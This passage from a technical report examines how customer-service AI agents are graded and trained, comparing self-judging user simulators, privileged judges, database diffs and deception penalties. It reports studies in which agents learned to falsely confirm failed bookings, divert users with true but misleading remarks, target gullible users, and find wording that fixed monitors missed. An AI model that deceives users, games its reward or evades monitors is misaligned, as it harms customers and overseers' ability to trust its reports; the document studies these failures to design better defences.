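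*τ³-Bench* added spoken conversations and a banking domain where the agent has to search 698 documents. It also corrected some wrong expected actions in the older tasks. Sierra still measures success in the banking tasks by the updates to the database, not by how convincing the conversation sounds.

### Rewards for getting closer

People wrote the original 165 retail and airline tasks, whereas LOGIGEN generates more than 20,000. One model writes a business policy and turns its rules into database constraints, so the database rejects forbidden changes with an error. Another model fills the database with cases near the limits of the rules. Two more roles, a client and a consultant, then pursue a goal through real tool calls. The final state of the database becomes the target, so the task has at least one solution. Finally, LOGIGEN writes the simulator's instructions using only what a user could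 see, leaving out tool names, internal identifiers and other clues to the solution.

Zeng and colleagues call the resulting split a "two-view protocol". The agent can use the policy, the tools and the starting database, but not the target database, which is reserved for grading. Their account is inconsistent about who sees the task description. In one passage, the agent receives it; in another, only the simulator does. The user's goal is hidden from the agent only in the second version.

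To compare two databases a and b, a program counts the rows that appear in one but not the other:

DIFF(a, b) = Σ |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|, summed over all tables T,

where △ is the symmetric difference, meaning the rows in exactly one of the two sets. The count ignores automatically assigned identifiers and timestamps. The final reward is 1 if DIFF(final, target) = 0 and 0 otherwise.

The same count can reward partial progress. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the starting database and the target. The proximity score after turn t is

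Pₜ = 1 − min(DIFF(sₜ, target), Δ₀) / (Δ₀ + ε),

where sₜ is the current database and ε prevents division by zero. A successful action earns Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, and an attempt that violates the policy earns a fixed penalty instead.

Suppose a correct refund changes one order's status and adds one row to a refunds table. The status change counts as two differences, because the old and new versions of the row each appear in only one database. The refund row counts as one, so Δ₀ = 3. If the agent adds the refund row first, the difference falls to 2 and the agent earns about 0.33. Changing the status then earns the other 0.67. The agent earns nothing for telling the customer about these changes.

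The formula is much less useful for the forbidden refund. If nothing in the database should change, Δ₀ is 0 and the proximity score is always 1. Only the penalty for violating a policy can discourage the agent from giving in during the conversation, and this works only if the database contains the relevant rule. The final reward doesn't have this problem, since any unwanted refund makes DIFF greater than 0.

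A 32B agent trained with LOGIGEN succeeded on 79.5% of *τ²-Bench* tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. Zeng and colleagues first trained it to imitate conversations that had reached the target database, then used reinforcement learning with the rewards above. This design can therefore produce a strong agent, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward, or whether a self-judging simulator would have done worse on the same tasks.

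### Models that judge against a record

A program is the better grader when the correct outcome can be written down exactly. It gives the same result every time and detects both missing and unwanted changes. But it can't easily check whether the agent asked for permission, explained a refusal honestly or understood what a customer meant. A model can assess all of these, though not always correctly, and it needs less custom software for each new domain.

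This last advantage is the main motivation for the TED framework, which Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*. They convert the correct outcome of a task into a list of short statements called grading notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A model then reads the user's messages, the agent's replies and a record of the tool calls, and decides whether the agent satisfied each note. It has no access to the database itself. The agent's progress is the share of notes it satisfied:

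progress = (1 / n) × Σ judge(noteⱼ), where each judgment is 0 or 1.

An agent that satisfies two of three notes scores 2/3. A developer who wants a stricter test can count only a score of 1 as success. Chong and colleagues run the judge several times on each note and take a majority vote to make it more reliable. They also use disagreements between runs to find unclear cases. If the judge accepts a note in a fraction z of its runs, that note contributes z(1 − z) / n² to the variance of the progress score, where n is the number of notes. This contribution is zero when all runs agree and largest when they split evenly.

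Grading notes probably help a model notice omissions. In the t-shirt case, a note requiring the agent to change the forgotten order would have directed the judge to check for that change. But notes are worse than a database comparison at catching unwanted extra actions. An agent that satisfies every note but also cancels an unrelated order could still get a progress score of 1, unless one of the notes rules this out.

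The wording of each success criterion also matters. A judge could mark "Agent should call the refund tool" as met even if the call failed, but "Agent should successfully refund the order" requires it to check the result.

In some experiments, Chong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to play the user and to judge the agent, and gave the judge privileged information. This suggests that developers sometimes consider the information more important than the choice of model.

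*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a much fuller view. It tests whether groups of three to five agents can share information without revealing secrets. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human resources agent must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. The benchmark tests every participant, so it has no separate simulated user, but it illustrates why a participant may be a bad grader. An agent that receives a secret may not know it was secret, and might rate the conversation highly because it learned something useful.

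The judge, GPT-5.2, sees what each agent knew at the start, was allowed to share and wanted to achieve. It also reads all public and private messages, with the recipients marked. It has lists, which the agents never see, of the facts each agent should learn and the facts it must not learn. The judge decides on each item, and fixed formulas turn these decisions into scores. For example, the rate of privacy violations is the number of leaks divided by the number of private facts, capped at 1.

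Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts. They agreed with each other 95.8% of the time and found 94.7% of the judge's decisions correct. The judge was 99.1% accurate on whether agents followed their rules for sharing facts, but only 82.1% accurate on privacy violations. YS and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the judge treating a mention of a topic as a leak. This mistake is fairly safe in a test, but in training it could teach agents to avoid harmless subjects.

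The headline figure may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers reviewed the judge's decisions instead of first making their own. However, a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded 360 transcripts. The two judges' rankings of 12 combinations of model and prompting method had a correlation of 0.92, which suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the choice of judge.

### When the right answer is no

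In most tasks, the customer's goal is a reasonable starting point for the judge's criterion. If the customer wants a table for four, the agent succeeds by booking one. But in the forbidden refund case, a single statement of the goal can't serve both the simulator and the judge. The simulator has to pursue the refund to put any pressure on the agent, while the judge has to pass the agent for refusing it.

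Pipecat handles this with two fields in the file that defines a simulation. The "goal" field defines what the simulated caller wants, and the "success" field gives the judge the criterion for whether the agent did its job. The documentation notes that the right outcome may be for the agent to say no, add a condition or hand the caller to someone else, in which case the success field should state that outcome. For the headphones, the goal might be "Get a full refund, and give up if the agent refuses twice", and the success criterion might be "The agent declines the refund, explains the 30-day limit and offers no credit".

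Unlike a database comparison, this criterion separates an honest refusal from an invented excuse or a misunderstanding.

Pipecat's judge would be less reliable on the failed refund. It receives the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result, and its instructions describe a completed call as stronger evidence than the agent's word. It might therefore treat a refund call that returned an error as proof that the refund went through. The documentation suggests writing expected values into the criterion and keeping the test data predictable, but this helps only if the developer anticipated the failure.

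A program can add a useful check on refusals. Pipecat lets the developer list the tool calls an agent should make, and the agent fails if it omits one or makes any other. The documentation recommends an empty list, which forbids all tool calls, for callers whom the agent should turn down. An empty list would be too strict in the headphones example if the agent has to look up the purchase date, so the list should then contain the lookup but not the refund.

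Another solution is to design the task so that a correct refusal leads to an action that changes the database. In one airline task from *τ-bench*, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse, then propose cancelling the reservation and booking a new one. If the customer accepts, the correct final database contains a cancellation and a new booking, so an agent fails if it does nothing or makes the forbidden change.

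## Whether flattery and pressure on the user still pay

A privileged judge rewards the refund itself, so misleading the customer should become much less profitable. The failed refund case gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose the refund tool breaks in 30% of episodes. An agent that always tells the truth earns 1 in the 70% of episodes with a real refund. If no grader rewards an admitted failure, it earns 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.70 whoever grades it. An agent that always claims success also earns 1 whenever the grader believes a false claim. If a share f of its false claims pass, its average is

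0.70 + 0.30 × f.

The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Grader | False claims that pass | Average reward for lying | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging simulator | 80% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Transcript-only judge | 40% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Privileged judge | 5% | 0.715 | 0.015 |

With these numbers, the privileged judge removes about 94% of the gain from lying that the simulator offers. But lying still earns slightly more reward than honesty, because a lie that the judge catches and an admitted failure both score 0. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all score 0, so the privileged judge makes updates that favor lying much rarer but produces none that discourage it.

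A large enough penalty for caught lies would make honesty the better strategy. If a lie about a broken tool goes undetected with probability f, and a caught lie scores −p, lying scores f − (1 − f) × p on average, so honesty scores higher once p exceeds f / (1 − f). That threshold is only about 0.05 for the privileged judge, compared with 0.67 for the transcript-only judge and 4 for the simulator. Neither the transcript-only judge nor the simulator could apply the penalty fairly without the log.

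The penalty may matter even if lying earns no reward, because agents seem to have the habit before this training begins. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that carry on after a failed tool call as if it had worked. The paper suggests that they have learned to produce answers that look complete and to treat error messages as minor glitches. If so, many false reports could persist under a reward that merely stops favouring them.

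### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence that agents trained for user approval can learn to mislead users. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, but Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The results are a poor guide to how often current systems would mislead users if trained this way.

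The agent worked in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and liked replies that encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
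- In political conversations, users preferred answers that matched their ideology.

After each reply, a language model estimated the user's rating from 1 to 10. In the booking setting, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced both the ratings and the user's messages, under separate instructions, making it a self-judging simulator. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

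The original model had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds it encouraged drug use and theft and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, mentioning the error tended to lower the rating. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should make the trip at all, or to ask for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

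The booking setting gave the agent unusually little reason to be honest. The tool failed every time, so the agent could never earn approval by making a real booking. The rating model's instructions said that the user didn't like errors, and the agent's own instructions said that users would not know about an error unless the agent mentioned it. With a tool that usually worked, the agent could have earned high ratings honestly, and it might have taken longer to learn to lie.

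In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users were "gameable", meaning that an agent could win their approval by harmful means. The other users preferred replies that discouraged harmful behavior. When only 2% were gameable, the agent still learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful behavior, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It could also learn from cues unrelated to gullibility, as in one variation where gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another variation, the two groups began with identical information, so the agent had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

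An agent like this would be hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also barely detected the change. Making the typical simulated user more sceptical would probably not solve the problem, since the agent can still exploit the few who are not.

### A veto that stopped the lies

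Williams and colleagues then tried something close to a privileged judge. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations it classified as harmful. The simulated user's approval still determined which remaining conversations became good or bad examples.

In the booking setting, this veto model had access to the tool calls and their results. Its instructions specified that the user did not, and listed hiding an error as an example of deception. However, its task was to judge whether the agent's replies were harmful, problematic or inappropriate, not whether the user got a booking or learned that the attempt had failed.

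The agent stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one example, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali in June and has mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. The flight search fails. Williams and colleagues had the agent write out its reasoning, and it planned to acknowledge the worry and suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. The plan did not include mentioning the failed search, and an agent could follow it without saying anything false.

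The veto model often missed this kind of steering, and problematic behavior remained common in the booking conversations it let through. A stronger model might do better. The tool's error message may also have contributed, because it ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. Both the agent and the veto model could have read that as a reason for the agent to talk the user out of booking.

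In the therapy and political settings, the veto model removed most of the harmful conversations, but the agent still became harmful, apparently by generalising from borderline replies that passed the filter and earned high ratings. Filtering seems a weak remedy if the agent is still rewarded for approval.

A judge that rewarded only real bookings would not reward the agent for dissuading a user, but it would not reward admitting the error either. If the tool were permanently broken, the agent would therefore have no incentive to admit the error rather than dissuade the user.

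### Penalties for misleading the user

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a penalty of the kind that the refund arithmetic calls for. Their agent's reward is

R − λ × V,

where R is the rating from an evaluator with a partial view, V is a score from 0 to 1 for a verified accusation of deception, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A monitor reads the full record and makes the accusation, and a separate model checks it against the evidence. If R lies between 0 and 1, a λ above 1 makes a fully verified deception unprofitable.

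In one test, the agent plays a professional who has made a mistake or is pursuing a hidden aim, and a user asks about it. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. Two versions use a fixed monitor, and the last trains the monitor alongside the agent.

| Agent | Before training | Rating only | Fixed monitor, verdict | Fixed monitor, checked critique | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
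| Gemma 3 4B | 88.3 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 60.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 22.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0 | 30.9 | 80.1 | 96.6 | 7.2 |

The results for the fixed monitors are erratic, with some standard deviations above 20 points. Training on ratings alone did not consistently increase deception here either, but the increase was clear in a search task, where the agent's use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to over 99% for all three models. The trained monitor reduced that to zero. With a fixed monitor, deception sometimes fell and then rose again as the agent found wording that the monitor missed, so access to the record was evidently not enough without a monitor that adapted to the agent.

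Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalised the effect of deception on the listener. A model estimates what the listener believes before and after the conversation, and a formula compares those beliefs with the true facts:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n.

Here φ lists the facts as 0 (false) or 1 (true), and b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n messages. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. A positive M means the listener ended up further from the truth.

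Suppose the only fact at issue is whether a refund went through, and it didn't. The customer initially gives a 0.5 probability that it did. If one false confirmation raises this to 0.9, M is +0.4. Saying nothing leaves M at 0, and an admission that lowers the probability to 0 gives −0.5. Admitting the failure therefore scores better on this measure than staying silent, which scores better than lying. A satisfaction rating could easily reverse that order.

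M correlated at 0.788 with people's ratings of deceptiveness in 60 dialogues, higher than the four other measures Abdulhai and colleagues tested. They then trained an 8B model to persuade a buyer to visit a house, with M as a penalty. After training, M averaged 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice, although it is a drop of about a quarter. Some of the loss may be desirable, since an honest seller of a house without a garage should attract fewer buyers who want one.

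This penalty covers only the facts on the list. If the list omits the failed flight search, an agent could talk a user out of a trip with true remarks about monkeys without being penalized.

### Pressure on simulated buyers

An agent can also pressure a customer without deceiving them. A sales agent might repeat its pitch until the customer gives in, and the log would correctly record a sale. Whether training rewards this depends on how simulated customers respond to pressure.

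*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Payment records showed that 793 of these conversations led to a purchase. Chen stopped 374 conversations at up to three points each. At each point, a simulator received the customer's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. Another model assigned the real message and the simulated one each to one of five stages, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

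Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. The share considering a purchase was 21.9% in the real messages and 40.1% in the simulated ones. One real parent wrote only that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked about the price. The next table groups the replies of buyers and non-buyers together by what the agent had just done.

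| Agent's previous message | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Response to an objection | 31.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% | 43.6% |

The extra interest after a pitch is by far the clearest difference. Chen also emphasises the lower resistance after a push to close, but resistance fell by the same 8.2 points after a neutral question, so the simulators may resist less in general, not just when an agent applies pressure.

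Chen's main measure is harder to interpret because the simulator did not know who would buy. Its messages were 0.40 stages too close to a purchase for eventual non-buyers, but only 0.09 for buyers. Even a perfect simulator without that knowledge would overstate the interest of people who later left and understate the interest of people who later paid. The figures for each sales tactic avoid this problem because they combine both groups.

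Chen may also underestimate how much prompting helped. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, brief or impatient, its average error fell from +0.24 stages to −0.04. It was 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. Chen concludes that the prompt merely moved the error from one group to the other. But a good simulator that didn't know the outcome would also be too high for non-buyers and too low for buyers.

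Chen did not train an agent on these simulators. If the reward depended on how interested the customer seemed, training would probably encourage too much pitching. A reward for completed purchases might be less distorted, because among non-buyers the share of messages at the deciding stage was 4.3% for both real and simulated customers. Small differences could still build up over a conversation. A privileged judge could not correct for this, because the log would accurately record that the simulated customer made the purchase.

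### How influence still reaches a separate judge

A separate judge usually grades a conversation and an outcome that customers helped to produce, even though it doesn't ask them for a rating. Influencing customers can therefore still raise an agent's grade in at least three indirect ways.

If the agent falsely confirms a refund, the customer might thank it and write that the refund is sorted out. A judge model could treat this as independent support for the agent's claim, even though the customer is only repeating it. Knowing the customer's hidden goal doesn't help the judge, because the customer appears to have achieved it. The judge can catch the error by checking the backend log, if the log includes the result of the refund call. A developer could also instruct the judge to use the customer's messages as evidence of what they requested and agreed to, but not of what the software did.

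Customers with their own tools can report results first-hand, but the judge should check those reports too. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark for user simulators, includes a simulated phone customer who says it is turning off airplane mode. It never calls the tool and the phone stays in airplane mode, but the episode still counts as a success.

The customer may also settle for less. If the refund tool is broken, the agent might persuade a customer who is entitled to their money back to accept store credit. Checking the log wouldn't catch this, because the credit is real and matches the customer's latest request. The judge would catch it by comparing the result with the customer's original hidden goal or with a reference outcome fixed in advance. In *UserProxyBench*, the agent's pass rate was on average 0.515 lower when the simulated user departed from its goal, so an agent that caused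 the departure would usually score lower, but so would an agent that did nothing to cause it.

Fixed checks don't catch every case. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for building more reliable simulators, reports that standard simulators sometimes compromise unconditionally when the agent struggles. With these simulators, 48.1% to 60.6% of the agent's successes came from conversations where the simulator broke its rules. Those figures include other violations, such as revealing information too early, so they don't measure how many successes came from a lowered request.

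Finally, the simulated customer can leave early. An agent that expects the refund to fail could promise to deal with it later, and the simulator might then send its stop signal. A judge that sees only the log could miss this, because the log may contain no error if the agent never called the tool. A judge that knows the customer's hidden goal can catch it by counting every unmet part of the goal as a failure. The exception is a refund that policy forbids, because the data is still correct if the customer leaves after a rude reply.

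If the developer discarded unfinished conversations, the agent could again raise its measured success rate by getting customers to leave. Suppose the agent fails in 30% of episodes and gets the customer to leave in half of those. Dropping these conversations raises the measured success rate from 0.70 to 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82, even though the agent issues no additional refunds.

### When the customer has a good reason to change their mind

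Judging the agent only by the user's original goal can be unfair. Suppose a customer wants a refund because their headphones won't connect. The agent finds a setting that fixes the problem, and the customer happily keeps the headphones. A judge that checks only for a refund would fail the agent even though it solved the customer's problem.

Now suppose the agent falsely says that refunds take six months, and the customer gives up and keeps the broken headphones. The database looks the same as before, and again the customer no longer wants a refund. A judge fails both agents if it uses the original goal and passes both if it uses the customer's final request.

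To tell these cases apart, the judge has to look at why the customer changed their mind. A reasonable rule is to accept the new goal only if the agent's relevant statements were true and the customer knew about any failure that affected the choice. This would rule out the diversion in the Bali example, because the customer never learns that the search failed. To apply the rule, the judge needs the log and the policy. The judge could also use a measure like that of Abdulhai and colleagues to check what the customer believed when they changed the request.

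Pressure is harder to deal with, because a customer can know all the facts and still give in just to end the conversation. The judge could reject changes that followed repeated requests after a clear refusal, but any limit on the number of requests would be somewhat arbitrary.

Task authors can avoid some of these judgments by writing acceptable changes into the goal. In the headphones example, the author might write that the customer wants a refund unless the agent gets the headphones working. This makes grading more consistent, but it only covers changes the author anticipated. For other changes, the developer could give a fresh copy of the simulator the true facts and ask whether it still prefers the new outcome. That would catch some diversions, though an agreeable simulator might approve of almost anything.

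### Rewarding an honest failure

If the refund tool is broken and the agent has no other way to return the money, the reward has to distinguish between ways of failing. Suppose an honest admission gets a reward of h, a false confirmation passes with probability f, and a diversion passes with probability d. If a pass gets 1 and anything the judge catches gets 0, honesty gives the agent the highest expected reward only if h is greater than both f and d.

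Both comparisons matter because, in the veto experiment, lies were unlikely to get past the veto model but many diversions did. With invented values of f = 0.05 and d = 0.5, a reward of 0.2 for honesty would discourage lying but leave diversion as the best option. A reward of 0.6 would make honesty the best option. The reward could be smaller if the judge caught diversions more reliably.

Rewarding honesty also gives GRPO a training signal. Suppose the tool fails in all eight attempts, and the model admits this in seven, for a reward of 0.5 each, and lies in one, for a reward of 0. Each admission then has an advantage of about +0.38, and the lie has one of about −2.65. When a simulator rewards only the lie, the advantages have the same magnitudes but opposite signs.

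The reward for admitting failure should stay below 1 and require a genuine attempt in the log, or the agent could skip the refund call and claim the tool was broken. An error in the log isn't enough, because the agent might have caused it by entering the wrong order number. Whether the agent caused the error is easier to judge when the broken tool is part of the task, since the developer then knows the agent could not have avoided the failure.

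*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, compares what the agent tells the user with a time-ordered record of its tool use, and separates misleading reports from honestly reported failures. A training reward would have to make the same distinction and also recognise when an agent diverts the user using only true statements.

For the broken refund tool, a developer might score admitting the failure and passing the case to a person at 0.6, talking the customer out of the refund at 0, and falsely confirming the refund at −0.5. The false confirmation should score lowest because a customer who believes the money is on its way has no reason to ask again.

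## How far the judge can be trusted

The refund calculations assumed that a privileged judge passes only 5% of false claims. Real judges can do much worse, even with the log in their input. Extra information usually makes a judge more accurate, but some kinds mislead it, and it can also overlook evidence it has.

### What a judge loses without the source

Kumar and colleagues describe an error with the same structure as the failed refund. Someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The assistant had retrieved a passage giving a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it answered that its passages did not settle the question. In three separate runs, a judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it. The judge flagged the answer once it could also read the passages.

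One experiment measured the effect of giving judges the source documents, using 1,100 claims from a fact-checking collection. It scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims the judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much changed the score by about 0.02, while supplying the documents raised it by about 0.2.

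The benefit was much smaller when the source was long. On summaries of long documents, one judge improved only from 0.689 to 0.700. The benefit may also be small in customer service, where a log can run to many pages of search results with one important error among them.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system acts on a judge's criticism. They used IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A model answered, received a judge's report and revised its answer once. The table gives the share of requirements that the answers met.

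| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| Judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of unmet requirements | 90% |

The judge without the instruction complained about requirements that the answer already met, and the model broke 331 requirements while fixing 90. The score fell every time with three rounds of this feedback on a subset of the tasks. In a later run, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the specific requirements, which is closer to a customer-service judge that reads the customer's request but not the shop's policy. The score still fell by 8 points.

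The harm was less clear on question answering, where feedback from a judge without the source lowered scores by 3.7 points, but simply asking the model to revise lowered them by 3.0. None of these experiments trained a model, so they show only that a badly informed critic can worsen the output of a system that relies on its feedback.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before most of their runs, and only 32 of the 81 they tested passed. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a theory of control systems failed, so the measured differences seem more trustworthy than the theory.

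### References that help and references that mislead

A developer who already has a correct answer might give the judge that answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, and on questions with a single correct answer. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Extra material for the judge | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
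|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the summaries, giving the judge a reference summary as well as the article removed about three quarters of the improvement that the article alone had brought. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both. This is probably because a good summary may include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge treated those facts as unsupported. The problem hardly arises on single-answer questions, because a correct answer has to match the reference.

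In customer service, the backend log is like the article, because it records what happened in the conversation being judged. The reference outcome is like the reference summary, and it should help if the task allows only one result, such as an order with no refund. But if the shop's policy allows either a replacement or store credit and the task's author listed only the replacement, a judge might fail an agent that correctly offered the credit.

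### Privileged judges as a source of reward

Better verdicts matter for training only if they lead to better agents. Two experiments tested this, though neither involved a simulated customer.

Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems in 18 languages. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4o-mini compared them in pairs. The judge's privileged information was a correct English solution, so it only had to decide which of the pair was closer in meaning to that solution. A solution's reward was the fraction of its seven comparisons that it won, plus three rewards from programs that checked the final answer, the format and the language.

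The judge was tested on solutions that combined the reasoning from one attempt with the final answer from another. The table shows how often the judge preferred the solution with correct reasoning.

| Pair of solutions | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning and answer, or both wrong | 76.4% | 85.8% |
| Both answers wrong, one with right reasoning | 46.5% | 59.9% |
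| Both answers right, one with wrong reasoning | 81.1% | 77.2% |

The reference made the judge worse at the last comparison. Perhaps the judge checks the reasoning less carefully when both final answers match the reference. Similarly, a judge that knows the correct final database could see that a customer-service agent reached it but overlook that the agent skipped a required confirmation.

The reference also made the judge's rankings more consistent. Without it, the judge more often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of scores can represent. However, the reference had a modest effect on the trained models, whose average accuracy was 64.6% with the privileged judge and 63.5% with the ordinary one. With the privileged judge, accuracy was higher on one set of translated mathematics problems (56.8% against 53.6%) and slightly lower on general knowledge (53.7% against 54.7%).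 The programs already rewarded correct final answers in both cases, which may have limited what the reference could add.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on a task that no program can grade well. The agent writes messages on a person's behalf and should neither leak private details nor omit what the recipient needs. Such messages are difficult for model judges to grade, as the errors of the SOTOPIA-TOM judge also suggest. The privileged information came from 599 people, who compared pairs of messages, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. When grading a new message, a judge could read the comments on two earlier messages for the same task.

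Agreement between judges rose with these annotations. Tamber and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Averaged over pairs drawn from four judges, κ rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

The researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves, and annotations raised the judges' agreement with those labels less than their agreement with each other. For leaks, the average κ was 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 when the judge saw annotations of a different message for the same task. It was 0.59 when the judge also saw what people had written about the message it was grading, but those comments would not be available in training. The majority vote of the annotators reached 0.62. Judges that read the same comments probably agree partly because they share the same mistakes, so agreement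 among judges is a poor substitute for checking them against careful labels.

The judge used in training was a fixed copy of the initial agent. Training with this judge, which had the annotations in its input, raised the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission from 13.3% to 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, and by 8 to 14 points for two smaller models. Using a separate reward model that was trained on the annotations but did not have them while grading raised the figure for Qwen3-8B only to 18.4%. When Tamber and colleagues used the original model as the judge without annotations or extra training, the agents got worse. This is fairly strong evidence that the right information can make an otherwise useless judge good enough to train on, although the judges in the final test also had human annotations.

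### Judges that have the log and still pass failures

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested judges on 2,160 conversations in which agents handled airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, the kind of task this debate is mainly about. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation with its tool calls and their results, but did not have the reference outcome. In one version, it also had the full policy.

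Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. The table compares their labels with four graders' verdicts on whether the agent handled the task correctly. Im weighted the figures to represent all 2,160 conversations.

| Grader | Agrees with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the reference outcome | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
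| Model with the log | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Model with the log and policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Program that checks only whether a change was due and took place | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |

The error rates are percentages of all conversations. People judged that the agent had failed in about 43% of them, so the model with the log passed roughly nine out of ten of the failed conversations. It gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so asking it several times and taking a majority vote would barely help.

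In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed data when the policy did not allow it. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that did not qualify, the agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. When Im removed the limits on how much of the conversation it could read, it still passed at least 10. The judge had the relevant evidence and did not act on it, like the veto model that read the booking tool's errors but let agents steer customers away.

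A stronger judge helps, but not enough. The strongest model that Im tested passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When it was given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

The simple program in the last row caught all 11 without a language model. It was bound to, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is the condition the program checks. A broader test counts any wrong decision by the agent about whether to change data, and people found 53 conversations with one. The simple program caught 24 of them, the comparison with the reference outcome caught 40, and four versions of the GPT-4.1 mini judge caught between 6 and 9.

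The sample is small, and Im was one of the two annotators. The two annotators found policy compliance hard to judge, and their agreement was only κ = 0.306 after they had discussed their criteria. Labeling every conversation compliant would have matched the final compliance labels better than any of the four graders did.

### When the reference outcome is wrong

The program with the reference outcome was the best grader in Im's comparison, but in 11.2% of all conversations it failed an agent that people thought had done well. Some of those errors may come from the reference outcomes.

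Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original *τ-bench* airline tasks warns that 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or instructions, including wrong passenger details and expected cancellations that the policy forbids. Princeton offers a cleaned set of the other 26 tasks. An agent that followed the policy perfectly could not get full marks on the original set, and training on it would penalise some correct decisions.

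Other tasks have more than one defensible answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found seven among the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*. In two of them, a customer complains about a delayed flight, and the policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The policy does not specify what to do if the customer wants compensation but keeps the booking, yet the reference outcome includes a certificate. Three models made 24 attempts at the two tasks and succeeded once. Most of the failures occurred because the models read the change or cancellation as a requirement.

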